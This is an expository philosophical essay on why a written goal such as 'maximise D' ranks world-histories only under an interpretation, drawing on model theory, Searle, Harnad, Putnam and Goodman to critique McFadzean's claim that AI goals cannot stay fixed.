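# Goal expressions and utility functions: why a written goal ranks outcomes only under an interpretation

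## Two kinds of object: a written goal and a function over histories

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, describes what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world could go, with higher numbers for the ways the agent prefers. In practice, people rarely have such a function. They write a goal down as an English sentence, a logical formula or a program that prints a score, each of which is a finite string of symbols. A string of symbols is a different kind of object from a function that maps possible worlds to numbers. The difference is easy to miss because a fluent reader of "collect as many diamonds as possible" sees at once which worlds would please the writer, and hardly notices adding an interpretation to the words.

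### Goals as strings

A string is a finite sequence of characters from a finite alphabet, such as the characters on a keyboard. A goal expression is a string that somebody means as a statement of a goal. For example, "Maximise D" is a goal expression of ten characters, counting the space.

Some goal expressions are formulas in a formal language. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen ways of stating an objective for reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from numerical rewards. One is linear temporal logic, whose formulas join basic statements with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators of time such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Someone must specify what p stands for before the formula "eventually p" can be true or false.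 It is then true of a trajectory (an endless sequence of states and actions) if p holds at some step, and the paper scores truth as 1 and falsehood as 0.

A goal can also be written as a program. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) asked people to invent single-player games for a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each by hand into a small program that runs on a record of what the player did and returns a score. The fragment `(once (agent_holds ball))` represents the player holding a ball. The names `agent_holds` and `ball` have this meaning only because an interpreter connects them with objects and events in the simulation.

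A reward machine has finitely many internal states and moves between them according to which basic statements are true of the agent's surroundings. Its states fix the reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts reward machines, which specify a procedure for rewarding the agent, with temporal logic formulas, which declare what should happen. If each reward has a finite name, the machine can be written out as a finite table, so it is a string like the other goal expressions.

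### Histories and the numbers on them

A world-history is one complete way things could go over all time, and Ω is the set of all world-histories. A utility function u: Ω → ℝ assigns a real number to each one. Decision theorists often use Ω for the set of outcomes, but they differ over how much an outcome includes. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) allows an outcome to be either the state in which a plan ends or the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime. It requires Ω to distinguish all the consequences that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. Complete world-histories meet this condition and draw more distinctions than it requires.

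Work on idealised learning agents often defines utility over interaction histories, which contain less than world-histories do. An interaction history is the list of actions the agent has sent out and observations it has received. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) uses a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each finite interaction history, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends this to infinite ones. A dark room with five diamonds in it and a dark room with none may produce the same interaction history, in which case a function on interaction histories must give both rooms the same number, while a function on world-histories can give them different numbers.

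Utility numbers are partly a matter of convention, as temperatures are. The decision-theory notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* make this comparison. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so the second is "twice as hot" only on the Celsius scale. The two scales differ only in their unit and zero point. The same is true of utility functions that represent the same preferences, by a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms (completeness, transitivity and three others), then some utility function u represents those preferences by its expected value, and any other function v that does so has the form v = a·u + b with a greater than 0, which is called a positive affine rescaling of u.

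The proof also gives a way to measure utility. The worst history gets the value 0 and the best gets 1. For any history in between, there is a gamble between the best and worst that the agent finds exactly as good as having that history for certain. The probability of the best history in that gamble is the in-between history's utility. Once the 0 and 1 are set by convention, the agent's preferences determine the values in between.

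Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has no meaning until it refers to a preference. They treat rewards, and even the values that accumulate from rewards, as part of a goal's form, and a preference among policies (rules for choosing actions) as its content. We can instead take the content to be a preference among world-histories and still keep their lesson that only what rescaling leaves unchanged counts as part of the goal.

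### How logic separates a formula from its truth

Abel and Ho borrow the terms "syntax" and "semantics" from linguistics and logic. Syntax covers which strings a language admits and how short ones combine into long ones, while semantics covers what the strings mean. The distinction is clearest in logic, because logicians define truth relative to an interpretation.

The sentence "He is killing all of them" is neither true nor false on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* uses it to introduce the idea of a structure. Once a speaker explains that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons in his loft, we can check whether the sentence is true. Interpreting a formal language takes two steps, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with a small example. The first is to choose a domain, the collection of things the language is about, and assign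 an object, property, relation or operation on that domain to each name, predicate and function symbol. The second is to define truth.

The definition of satisfaction starts with the shortest formulas and builds up to longer ones. A structure M satisfies an equation when it assigns the same object to both sides. M satisfies "φ and ψ" when it satisfies both φ and ψ. It satisfies "not φ" when it does not satisfy φ, and "for every x, φ" when φ holds whichever member of the domain x stands for. These clauses are the same for every structure because they give the meaning of the logical words. Structures differ only in their domains and in what they assign to the other symbols.

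The formula "for every x there is a y such that y + y = x" can be true or false depending on how it is interpreted, even though the string stays the same. If the domain is the integers and + means addition, the formula is false, since no integer doubled gives 3. If the domain is enlarged to all fractions, it is true. If the domain is the positive real numbers and + means multiplication, it is also true, but it now means that every positive real number has a positive square root.

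A formula with free variables works similarly, but it sorts things within one structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the integers, the pair (−3, −6) satisfies v₁ + v₁ = v₂ and the pair (2, −4) does not.

Under a fixed interpretation, a sentence such as "there is a diamond in the room" is true in some world-histories and false in others, so it picks out a set of them. Wellman and Doyle define a proposition as such a set, a subset of Ω, and then treat goals as constraints on preference. A sentence therefore yields at most a two-valued utility function, 1 inside the set and 0 outside. A term for a quantity, such as "the number of diamonds", has a numerical value in each history, so it can rank histories more finely.

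### One sentence, three histories

Suppose the goal expression is "maximise D" and there are three world-histories. In h1, there are five diamonds in the dark. In h2, there are no diamonds, but five photographs of diamonds are in front of a camera. In h3, two diamonds are in the camera's view. Each arrangement lasts for the whole history, so we can ignore time.

| History | Contents | Value if D counts diamonds | Value if D counts diamond images on the camera |
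|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | five diamonds in the dark | 5 | 0 |
| h2 | five photographs before the camera | 0 | 5 |
| h3 | two diamonds in view | 2 | 2 |

The order from best to worst is h1, h3, h2 if D counts diamonds, and h2, h3, h1 if D counts images. Two agents with the same ten-character goal, each using a different one of these readings, would work against each other whenever the choice was between h1 and h2.

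The two columns rank h1 and h2 in opposite order, but they are not exact opposites, because both place h3 two-fifths of the way from the worst history to the best. On the diamond reading, h3 is as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of h1 and a 60 per cent chance of h2. On the image reading, the chances are 40 per cent for h2 and 60 per cent for h1. Both agents would therefore prefer a fair coin toss between h1 and h2, worth 2.5 on average on the original scale, to h3, though they would hope for different results.

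Different strings can also express the same goal. If we read D as the number of diamonds, "maximise 2D + 3" gives 13, 3 and 7. These rescale to 1, 0 and 2/5, the same values as for the shorter string.

### The parts of a representational scheme

A representational scheme is everything needed to get from a goal expression to values. The resulting valuation of world-histories is the expression's evaluative content under that scheme. It helps to divide a scheme into three parts (rules of combination, binding and correspondence) because each can change while the others stay the same. This division is meant to aid explanation and is not standard in logic or decision theory.

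Interpreting a sentence in logic requires only the clauses for the logical words and an assignment that maps symbols directly to things. An agent that plans also has a world-model between the symbols and the things, which is the representation it uses to predict what will happen. A world-model has an ontology, the kinds of objects, states and properties it contains, and variables for them. Many of these variables are latent, meaning that the agent infers them and never observes them directly, such as the number of diamonds in a dark room.

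Suppose the agent's world-model has a variable n for the number of diamonds and a variable k for the number of diamond images on the camera. Three steps then lead from "maximise D" to the first column of values. Binding links the symbol D to the variable n. Correspondence links n to the actual number of diamonds, which is a function N on Ω with N(h1) = 5, N(h2) = 0 and N(h3) = 2. Together, these two links make the number of diamonds the referent of D, meaning the thing or property that D picks out. Under the rules of combination, "maximise" gives each history the quantity's value in that history and treats more as better, so u = N.

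Change the binding alone, so that D goes to k, and the values become 0, 5 and 2.

A failure of correspondence can produce the same change even when the binding is intact. Suppose the builders set up the model with the lights on and no photographs in the room, so that the number of diamonds and the number of images always agreed. They labelled the variable n "diamonds", but n tracks the number of images. D is still bound to n, and the values are again 0, 5 and 2. Binding D to a better variable can correct a bad binding, but it corrects a failure of correspondence only if the model contains another variable, or a combination of variables, that tracks the number of diamonds.

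The rules of combination are also conventions of English, even one as familiar as the meaning of "maximise". In a language where "maximise" meant what "minimise" means in English, "maximise D", with D as the number of diamonds, would give h1, h2 and h3 utilities of −5, 0 and −2. The order is h2, h3, h1, as on the camera reading, but the utility function is different. Rescaled so that h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, it puts h3 at 3/5, so this agent would refuse the coin toss that the other two accepted. Someone who saw only how the agent ranked the three histories could not tell whether it interpreted "maximise" or "D" unusually, but could find out by offering it gambles.

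### More utility functions than strings

How many utility functions can strings express? Fix one scheme, and the answer follows from a comparison of two infinite sizes.

Strings over a finite alphabet are countable, which means that one can put them in a single list where each string comes after only finitely many others. An alphabet of k characters has kⁿ strings of length n, so there are finitely many strings of each length. One can therefore make such a list by ordering the strings by length, and alphabetically within each length.

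Utility functions do not fit in such a list, even with only three histories. Some functions give h2 the value 0, h1 the value 1 and h3 a number t between them. No two of these are rescalings of each other. If v = a·u + b, then b = 0 because both functions give h2 the value 0, and a = 1 because both give h1 the value 1, so v = u. Each t therefore gives a different goal. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that the values of t are uncountable. For any list of them, we can construct a number whose nth decimal digit is 4 if the nth number on the list has a 5 in that place, and 5 otherwise. This number lies between 0 and 1 and differs from every number on the list.

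There are only countably many strings, and a scheme pairs each with at most one utility function, so it can express at most countably many functions. Nearly all utility functions therefore have no expression. If t is chosen uniformly at random, the probability that some string expresses the resulting function is zero. A different scheme may express different functions, but it still leaves out just as many.

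With three histories, the result depends on strength of preference, since there are only thirteen possible rankings, including ties, and a short list covers them. When Ω is infinite, even the rankings are uncountable, because each way of dividing the histories into a better set and a worse set gives a different ranking. Over three histories, the missing functions also do little practical harm. A string can contain the decimal 0.414214, or one with more digits, so a scheme that reads decimals in the ordinary way can approximate every t as closely as needed. Limits that come from the form of a language can matter more. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem on Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's most recent experience, not the whole history. It shows that some divisions of an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable match no Markov reward function, even though rewards can be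 any real numbers, so the shortage of strings is not the cause.

If the scheme can vary, any string can be paired with any utility function f, because nothing in the definition of a scheme forbids it. The rules of combination needn't be strange. "Maximise" can keep its English meaning while D refers to the quantity that equals f(h) in each history h, and "maximise D" then expresses f. There may be no word for that quantity in any human language, and no sensible agent might track it, but it is a function on Ω, just as the number of diamonds is. No single scheme gives every utility function a string, but for each utility function there is a scheme under which "maximise D" expresses it. The claim that a written goal, taken by itself, has no content starts from this fact.

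## The argument that a written goal has no content by itself

David McFadzean states the claim most explicitly in *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (2025), a self-published paper dated 16 December that lists the language model ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. McFadzean publishes work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want) under the name Axionic Agency. An AI system that studied the Axionic papers has published notes on each one, with the definitions, lemmas and short proofs. The index page for these notes, *Axionic Papers*, describes them as working notes and names Axionic Agency Lab as the authoritative source.

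In the notes' version of the paper, an agent has a world-model M_w, a goal expression G and two further parts. A self-model M_s represents the agent's own causal role, such as what its arm can reach. An interpretation operator I ties the symbols of G to referents, picks out the aspects of the predictions that matter, and combines the predicted futures into a value:

I : (G, M_w, M_s) → ℝ

Suppose a robot in a dark room has the goal "maximise D". M_w predicts where the diamonds will be if a drawer opens, M_s records that the robot can open the drawer, and I connects D with diamonds and assigns a value to the result. Without the models, in the notes' wording, "G has no referents and therefore no evaluative content".

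### Why a longer goal does not help

The agent that counts diamonds and the agent that counts diamond images have the same written goal but want different things. The content of a goal must therefore depend on something besides the string.

In *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), a researcher writing as tsvibt defended a similar view two years before McFadzean. tsvibt calls the element that determines a mind's ultimate effects the "telopheme", and the smallest set of other elements that gives it this role the "telophore". A utility function without a telophore is "just an inscription on a box". A decision theory (a rule for choosing among actions) cannot serve as the telophore by itself, because without a world-model it cannot turn a stated goal into effects.

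tsvibt also raises the case of an agent whose utility function is encrypted, and leaves open whether the encrypted text still counts as a telopheme. One kind of cipher, the one-time pad, shows how little the text may settle. It shifts each character by an amount that a secret key specifies. Some key turns a given ten-character ciphertext into "maximise D", and another key turns the same ciphertext into "minimise D", which also has ten characters. Someone who holds only the ciphertext knows how long the goal is and nothing else about it.

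Adding definitions to a written goal does not remove the need for an interpretation. Suppose the builders append a dictionary to the goal: "D is the number of diamonds. A diamond is a crystal of carbon in which each atom bonds to four others." For every utility function, there is still some scheme under which the longer string expresses it. The builders can also define "carbon", "atom" and "bond", and add "read all of this as ordinary English", but each addition is more text to interpret. The definitions in a finite dictionary either stop at words that it does not define or run in a circle.

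A reader who already understands "carbon", "atom" and "bond" can work out what "diamond" means from its definition. A good dictionary therefore reduces the number of words whose meaning must come from outside the dictionary, but it cannot reduce that number to zero.

A goal written as a program also needs an interpretation, even though the program can run without anyone reading it. Suppose a reward program returns `found / 2`, where `found` is a whole number of diamonds. Python 2 rounds the result down, so six diamonds and seven diamonds both score 3. Python 3 gives 3 and 3.5. An agent that maximises the score is therefore indifferent between six and seven diamonds under Python 2 but prefers seven under Python 3. The builders could append the source code of the Python 3 interpreter, but that would settle the matter only for a machine that already runs that source code correctly. The chain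 of interpreters ends at a processor, a physical object whose circuits respond to the code in a fixed way without needing a reader.

The regress also bears on the wider philosophy from which McFadzean's paper takes its name. According to the summary in *Conditionalism* (2025), every claim to truth depends on conditions, often unstated ones, and only statements of the form "If X, then Y" have truth values. We can rewrite "h1 is better than h2" as "If D refers to the number of diamonds, then h1 is better than h2" to state a hidden assumption. But the if-clause is another appended dictionary that needs interpreting too, and adding more if-clauses doesn't remove that need.

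### Harnad's dictionary and Searle's room

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the best-known form of the regress in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asks how the meanings of symbols could be intrinsic to a system that manipulates them by their shape, rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compares this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry leads to more Chinese characters.

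Harnad proposes connecting some symbols to representations that are not symbols. Iconic representations resemble the sensory input that an object produces, and categorical ones pick out the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. Once some words get their meanings this way, a learner can use a dictionary to learn others. For example, a learner who understands "horse" and "stripes" can acquire "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" without having seen one.

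John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes a more ambitious argument, that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules let him match symbols by shape and hand some back. To the people outside, the batches are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are good answers, but he understands none of it. SIUE's *Searle*, a Southern Illinois University outline of a later article by him, gives the general principle that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, because the same system of symbols can be interpreted in infinitely many ways.

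McFadzean and Searle both argue that a string has no content by itself, but they disagree about what would give it content. For McFadzean, the agent's model supplies the referents. Searle's argument would treat that model as more symbols in the room, since its variable for the number of diamonds is a number in a computer's memory. One standard response to Searle, listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* as the robot reply, is to connect the room to cameras and limbs. Searle answered that the cameras would only give the man in the room more symbols, and he would have no idea where they came from.

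If that answer holds for goals, adding a world-model leaves a goal as empty as before. Otherwise, the camera must add something, and the natural candidate is a reliable connection between the variable and actual diamonds. This connection is the part of a representational scheme called correspondence. McFadzean's operator cannot account for it, because its only inputs are the expression and the two models.

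The omission is deliberate. McFadzean's non-technical post, *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), argues that goals apply to an agent's internal representations of possible futures and not to the world itself. *galatea and the windup toy*, another writer's post, also holds that goals have meaning only within the map and not the territory. An agent can choose only by using its predictions, but it doesn't follow that it cares about the predictions themselves. A gardener decides whether to water a plant by consulting her beliefs about the soil, but she wants a living plant. If she learns that her beliefs were wrong and the plant is dead, she doesn't count the goal as met.

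Goals also require less than Searle asked for. For "maximise D" to favour h1 over h2 in a robot's choices, some variable has to track the number of diamonds, and the robot has to choose actions that it predicts will raise that variable. The robot doesn't have to understand the word "diamond" to do this, so its goal could rank histories even if Searle is right about understanding.

### Three claims in one argument

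The popular version of McFadzean's argument starts from the fact that symbols need interpreting. The rest consists of three claims that need different support: a string has no content without a scheme for interpreting it, many schemes fit a string equally well, and therefore no goal stays fixed.

In logic, the claim that a string has no content without a scheme is close to a definition. Truth is a relation between a sentence and a structure, so calling a formula true without naming a structure is like calling a town "north of" without saying north of what. The claim is therefore correct, but it is only about what kind of thing a string is. It doesn't show that the goals people write lack content in use, because people write them in a language that already has speakers.

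The claim that many schemes fit equally well requires a standard of fit. If every logically possible scheme fits, then every utility function fits every string, but so does any other meaning. Serious versions of the claim hold something fixed, such as the truth of every sentence that speakers accept, and then show that more than one assignment of referents still fits. The permutation argument does this by systematically swapping objects. McFadzean holds predictive accuracy fixed. A standard that also includes how a community uses a word and what caused an agent to use it may rule out more schemes.

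McFadzean's own work is inconsistent on this point. *The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025), a post published three days before the December paper, describes interpretation as a search for truth, not an arbitrary choice. It argues that an agent which reinterpreted "paperclips" as "anything I find interesting" would be deceiving itself and would damage its ability to predict. But an agent whose model has separate variables for paperclips and interesting things can move the word "paperclips" from one to the other without changing either variable's value or any forecast. The December paper depends on this possibility, since it argues that accurate prediction doesn't determine which parts of a model a goal refers to. If accuracy did rule out the convenient reading, it would be one of the constraints on meaning that the paper says are missing.

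The post gives a better reason against the convenient reading: an instruction is an act of communication, and the agent can work out what its author meant. But this is a fact about the author's scheme. It bears on the agent's own goal only if the agent interprets the instruction as its author did.

The availability of other schemes doesn't make an agent's goal change over time. A driver can take the same road between two towns every day for thirty years, even if four others are equally good. To conclude that no goal stays fixed, the argument also needs the premises that the agent's scheme will change as it learns and that this change will alter the ranking of histories or the strength of the preferences among them. McFadzean's main theorem is that intelligence and learning don't guarantee a fixed goal, which is weaker than the non-technical post's conclusion that goals cannot be stable at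 all.

The post's main example is the goal "cure cancer", set in 1950. The post says that cancer then counted as a single disease, that science later divided it into hundreds of distinct failures of genes and cells, and that the meaning of "cure" fragmented as a result. This account is simplified, since doctors in 1950 already distinguished leukaemia from solid tumours. But even if we grant it, a history in which every cancer is curable still ranks above one in which only leukaemia is, which ranks above one in which none is. The old goal lacked an exact value for the middle history. The example therefore supports the need to fill gaps in a ranking, but not the need to reverse it.

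### A number for every history

As written in the notes, the operator returns one real number for a given goal and pair of models. A single number cannot rank outcomes, and a difference between two such numbers cannot show that a goal's meaning has changed.

Suppose the robot reads D as the number of diamonds and thinks two histories are equally likely: h1, with five diamonds, and h3, with two. If the number the robot gets is an expected value, it is 3.5. When the robot finds out that it is in h3, the number falls to 2 because its beliefs have changed, although its goal has not. A robot with the original beliefs and the goal "maximise 2D + 3" gets 10, although it has the same preferences as the robot that got 3.5.

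The repair is to let interpretation return a function, and to keep the agent's beliefs out of it. Write Ω_M for the set of histories that a model M can describe. Interpretation then yields a valuation of those descriptions:

I(G, M) = û, where û : Ω_M → ℝ

Correspondence is a second function, c : Ω → Ω_M, which takes each world-history to its description in the model. Together they give the utility function:

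u(h) = û(c(h))

A failure of correspondence, such as a variable labelled "diamonds" that really tracks images, changes c but not û. Someone who inspected only the robot's internal valuation therefore couldn't tell a robot that pursues diamonds from one that pursues pictures of them.

The agent uses its beliefs when it chooses an action. The value of an action a is the sum of P(w | a)·û(w) over the described histories w, where P(w | a) is the probability of w if the agent does a, as given by its world-model and self-model. A goal keeps its content across two schemes when the resulting utility functions u and u′ are positive affine rescalings of each other. The goal of the robot that learned it was in h3 meets this condition, and so does the goal "maximise 2D + 3".

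Other papers in McFadzean's series come closer to this form. In the notes on the companion paper, *The Interpretation Operator* (2025), the operator takes a goal term and a model and binds the term to a referent inside the modelled world, rather than returning a number. Some terms have no acceptable referent in some models, so the operator is a partial function, and the valuation is undefined in those cases. The notes' glossary, *Key Concepts*, describes a later paper in which a goal marks out a "satisfaction region" within a space of modelled possibilities. Such a region is equivalent to a two-valued function on descriptions.

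### From different models to different values

McFadzean supports the claim that many schemes fit with two lemmas about models. Lemma 1 states that any non-trivial domain has several world-models that predict equally well but divide the world up differently internally. The short proof in the notes cites the freedom to choose latent variables and levels of abstraction, and that observation alone does not always reveal the direction of causation. Lemma 1a adds that models that predict equally well can disagree about causes, latent variables and the effects of interventions.

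A barometer illustrates the point about causes. Suppose storms come on 20 per cent of days, and the needle reads low on 90 per cent of stormy days and 10 per cent of calm ones. A model in which storms move the needle and a model in which the needle causes storms can both fit these figures exactly. They give different predictions for what happens if someone pushes the needle down. In the first model the chance of a storm stays at 20 per cent, and in the second it rises to about 69 per cent. An onlooker cannot tell the models apart, but McFadzean's agent has a self-model and acts, so if it can push the needle, it will soon find that one of them predicts badly.

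This objection does not rule out the freedom to choose latent variables. One model could store the number of diamonds n and the number of photographs p, while another stores the total s = n + p and the difference d = n − p. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so the two models make the same predictions about everything, including the results of any action, and Lemma 1 holds for them.

Proposition 1 is meant to extend this difference to goals. It states that for any "non-degenerate" goal expression G, there are two admissible world-models under which I gives different results while the self-model stays the same. The argument in the notes is that G, being finite, refers to a finite set of predicates, and that different models map those predicates to different internal structures. This doesn't establish that the resulting values differ, and the two models of the room have different structures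 but give the same value.

| History | D as n, in the first model | D as (s + d)/2, in the second | D as s, in the second | D as d, in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1: five diamonds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| h2: five photographs | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| h3: two diamonds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the binding in the second model ties D to (s + d)/2, every value stays the same even though the internal structure differs. The values change only if the binding doesn't account for the new variables. An operator restricted to a single stored variable would have to use either s, which makes photographs as good as diamonds, or d, which makes photographs count against the goal.

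McFadzean can fairly reply that an operator that compensates must already have some standard for what to preserve, and that neither the string nor accurate prediction supplies one. This supports the claim that, given the same string and equally accurate models, some operators preserve the goal's content and others do not, but it doesn't show that any given operator must change that content.

Proposition 1 is more convincing where compensation is impossible. If a robot can learn about the room only through the camera, and its actions never depend on what lies in the dark, a model that records only images would predict everything the robot will ever observe. No combination of that model's variables tracks the number of diamonds, so an operator must give D a different meaning in that model or none at all. The proposition is therefore most convincing for goals about things that make no difference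 to what the agent can observe. "Non-degenerate" also has to exclude some goals at the other extreme, since McFadzean accepts that a goal defined as an exact pattern of bits is stable, though trivial.

The argument depends very little on G being finite. Even an infinite string would need an interpretation. If it listed a name for every history with a number beside it, the names would still refer to nothing until something connected them with histories. Finiteness matters only to the regress, because a finite dictionary must either leave some words undefined or define words in a circle. An infinite dictionary could avoid both, but the meaning of each word would always depend on that of another.

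### The string and the agent that runs it

The setting "20" on a thermostat specifies a temperature only in combination with the thermostat's circuits, though no person has to interpret it. If the circuits work in Celsius, the thermostat keeps the house at 20°C. If they work in Fahrenheit, the same setting leaves the heating off until the house cools to 20°F, nearly 7°C below freezing.

When a robot uses the stored string "maximise D" to choose actions, its code treats D in a particular way and its sensors connect its variables to features of its surroundings. A running agent therefore always has some scheme for interpreting its goal, even if the scheme is crude or not the one its builders intended. The claim that a written goal has no content by itself applies to the text that engineers copy from one machine to another, and does not imply that a machine using that text has no goal.

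It can also be hard to separate the goal from the rest of the agent. In a comment on the 2023 post, tsvibt concedes that the telopheme and the telophore do not separate cleanly, because a mind can value a process or a way of thinking for its own sake. For example, an agent that values reasoning honestly cares about part of the machinery that interprets its goals. A utility function on world-histories can take this into account, because a complete history includes what happens inside the agent. But changing the agent's scheme may then also change how good the history is.

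A thermostat's wiring seems to determine which temperature scale it uses. A robot's variable for diamonds is harder to interpret, because the same wiring may respond to diamonds, to diamonds in good light, and to anything that looks enough like a diamond. All three descriptions can match everything the robot has done so far, but they assign different values to a room it has not yet entered.

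## How many interpretations fit the same goal

Some rival interpretations from logic are stranger than the three descriptions of the robot's diamond variable, and harder to exclude. Hilary Putnam, a philosopher and logician at Harvard, showed how to change what nearly every word in a language refers to without changing whether any sentence is true. His construction causes fewer problems for written goals than the disagreement about the next room, because a goal can still give every history the same value when its words refer to entirely different things.

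### Swapping the objects

*Models and Reality* (Putnam, 1980) describes an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats, while every other predicate changes to fit. If each cat is paired with a dog, "cats purr" stays true because "purr" now applies to the dogs paired with purring cats.

The general method builds a second interpretation J from any interpretation I of a language over a domain U. It uses a permutation π, which sends each object in U to an object in U so that every object is reached from exactly one object. If a name refers to a under I, it refers to π(a) under J. If a predicate applies to the members of a set S under I, it applies under J to the members of π(S), the set of objects that π reaches from S. If a relation holds between x and y under I, it holds between π(x) and π(y) under J.

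Every sentence has the same truth value under J as under I. We can check this by starting with the shortest sentences and building up. "a is F" is true under I when a is in S, and true under J when π(a) is in π(S), which happens in exactly the same cases. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also have the same truth value under both, because it depends only on the truth values of their parts. The same holds for sentences built with "for every x", because as x runs through the whole domain, so does π(x).

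In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam extended the result from the actual world to every possible world. As an example, he reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" using two new predicates, "cat*" and "mat*", whose referents depend on the circumstances.

| Circumstances | "Cat*" applies to | "Mat*" applies to |
|---|---|---|
| a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees |
| a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats |
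| no cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks |

"A cat* is on a mat*" is true in the first two rows and false in the third, since no cherry sits on a quark. It is therefore true in the same possible worlds as "a cat is on a mat", even though "cat*" refers to cherries in many of those worlds.

In his appendix, Putnam states a general theorem that if at least one predicate applies to some things but not to everything in at least one possible world, then a different interpretation makes the same sentences true in every possible world. Ed Keenan noticed that identity, treated as an ordinary relation in a world of two things, is a counterexample, because each thing is identical only with itself and no permutation changes that. Barr (1997), in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, corrects the theorem by proving that it fails for such relations on finite domains but holds on infinite ones, where it needs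 a harder proof than Putnam's. "Diamond" can still be reinterpreted, because whenever a predicate of single things applies to some of them and not to others, a permutation can move one of its referents out and another thing in.

### The count stays the same

In the "maximise D" example, h1 has five diamonds in the dark, h2 has five photographs, and h3 has two diamonds in view. Suppose each history also has a shelf with five cups in the next room. Let π swap each diamond with a cup in h1, leave everything in place in h2, and swap the two diamonds with two of the cups in h3.

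| History | D under I | D under J | Value under I | Value under J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | five diamonds | five cups | 5 | 5 |
| h2 | nothing | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | two diamonds | two cups | 2 | 2 |

Changing the referents has left the values unchanged. A permutation maps distinct objects to distinct objects, so a set and its image always have the same number of members.

The result extends beyond counting to any goal that values a history only by which sentences are true in it. J makes the same sentences true in each history as I does, so u_J(h) = u_I(h) for every h. For such a goal, a rival interpretation can change the value of a history only if it changes the truth value of some sentence there. Several assignments of things to words can therefore fit equally well (indeterminate reference) without several valuations of histories fitting equally well (indeterminate evaluation).

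The other words have to be reinterpreted along with D. For example, in "maximise the number of diamonds in the room", if "diamond" refers to the cups and "in the room" keeps its ordinary meaning, every history scores 0, because the cups are next door. Under J, "in the room" applies to the partners of the things in the room, and the scores are again 5, 0 and 2.

Under J, the robot runs the same code, moves its arm in the same way and picks up the same stones. J only redescribes what the robot does, much as English can describe the same sale in two ways. Abbott and Hauser (1995), in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, point out that "the woman sold a car to the man" and "the man bought a car from the woman" are true in the same circumstances, although their parts differ in meaning. An agent told to maximise the number of cars that people sell would therefore rank outcomes the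 same way as an agent told to maximise the number that people buy.

Even a goal about one particular person can rank outcomes the same way when its words are reinterpreted. Under some interpretation J, "Anna" in "keep Anna alive" refers to her neighbour Ben, and "alive" applies to whatever is paired with a living thing. Because Ben is paired with Anna, a history in which Anna dies still scores worse than one in which she lives.

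All this depends on J preserving truth in every possible history. An interpretation that preserves only the truths about the actual history can change a goal's ranking much more. It could let D refer to diamonds in the actual history and to photographs in all the others. Every sentence about the actual history would keep its truth value, but the value the goal assigns to every other history could change. An agent choosing among actions compares histories that mostly never occur, so this change could affect its choices. Putnam's strengthening of his theorem to cover all possible worlds therefore made it less troubling for goals, although it made it more troubling for theories of reference.

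### Readings that agree only on the cases so far

A learner sees finitely many examples of how a word is used, not every sentence in every possible history. Interpretations that fit all of those examples can still rank outcomes differently.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard illustration in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain time, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before that time is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that time.

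A similar word can replace "diamond". Let "diaglass" apply to diamonds the robot examined during training and to glass beads it did not examine. Suppose the robot examined two trays, while two drawers remain locked.

| Place | Contents | Examined? | Value if D means "diamond" | Value if D means "diaglass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first tray | 4 diamonds, 1 bead | yes | 4 | 4 |
| second tray | 6 beads | yes | 0 | 0 |
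| left drawer | 3 diamonds | no | 3 | 0 |
| right drawer | 8 beads | no | 0 | 8 |

A robot that counts diamonds and a robot that counts diaglass had identical scores during training, but if each can save the contents of only one drawer, the first opens the left drawer and the second opens the right.

The drawers hold eleven things, so there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways of sorting them into Ds and non-Ds, all of which fit the trays. Of these readings, 67 favour the left drawer, 1,816 favour the right and 165 make the drawers equally good, so the trays alone don't determine which drawer is better. We can't tell from these counts which reading a learner will adopt. More readings favour the right drawer mainly because it holds more things, and nobody has reason to treat every sorting as equally likely.

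A permutation cannot produce this reversal. It could send the three diamonds in the left drawer to three beads in the right one, but it would also change what "in the left drawer" applies to, so the count for the left drawer would still be 3. The "diaglass" reading changes only what "diamond" applies to, so some sentences change truth value. For example, "the left drawer contains a diamond" and "every diamond is made of carbon" become false. A standard of fit that included those sentences would exclude the reading, but a record of the two trays does not include them.

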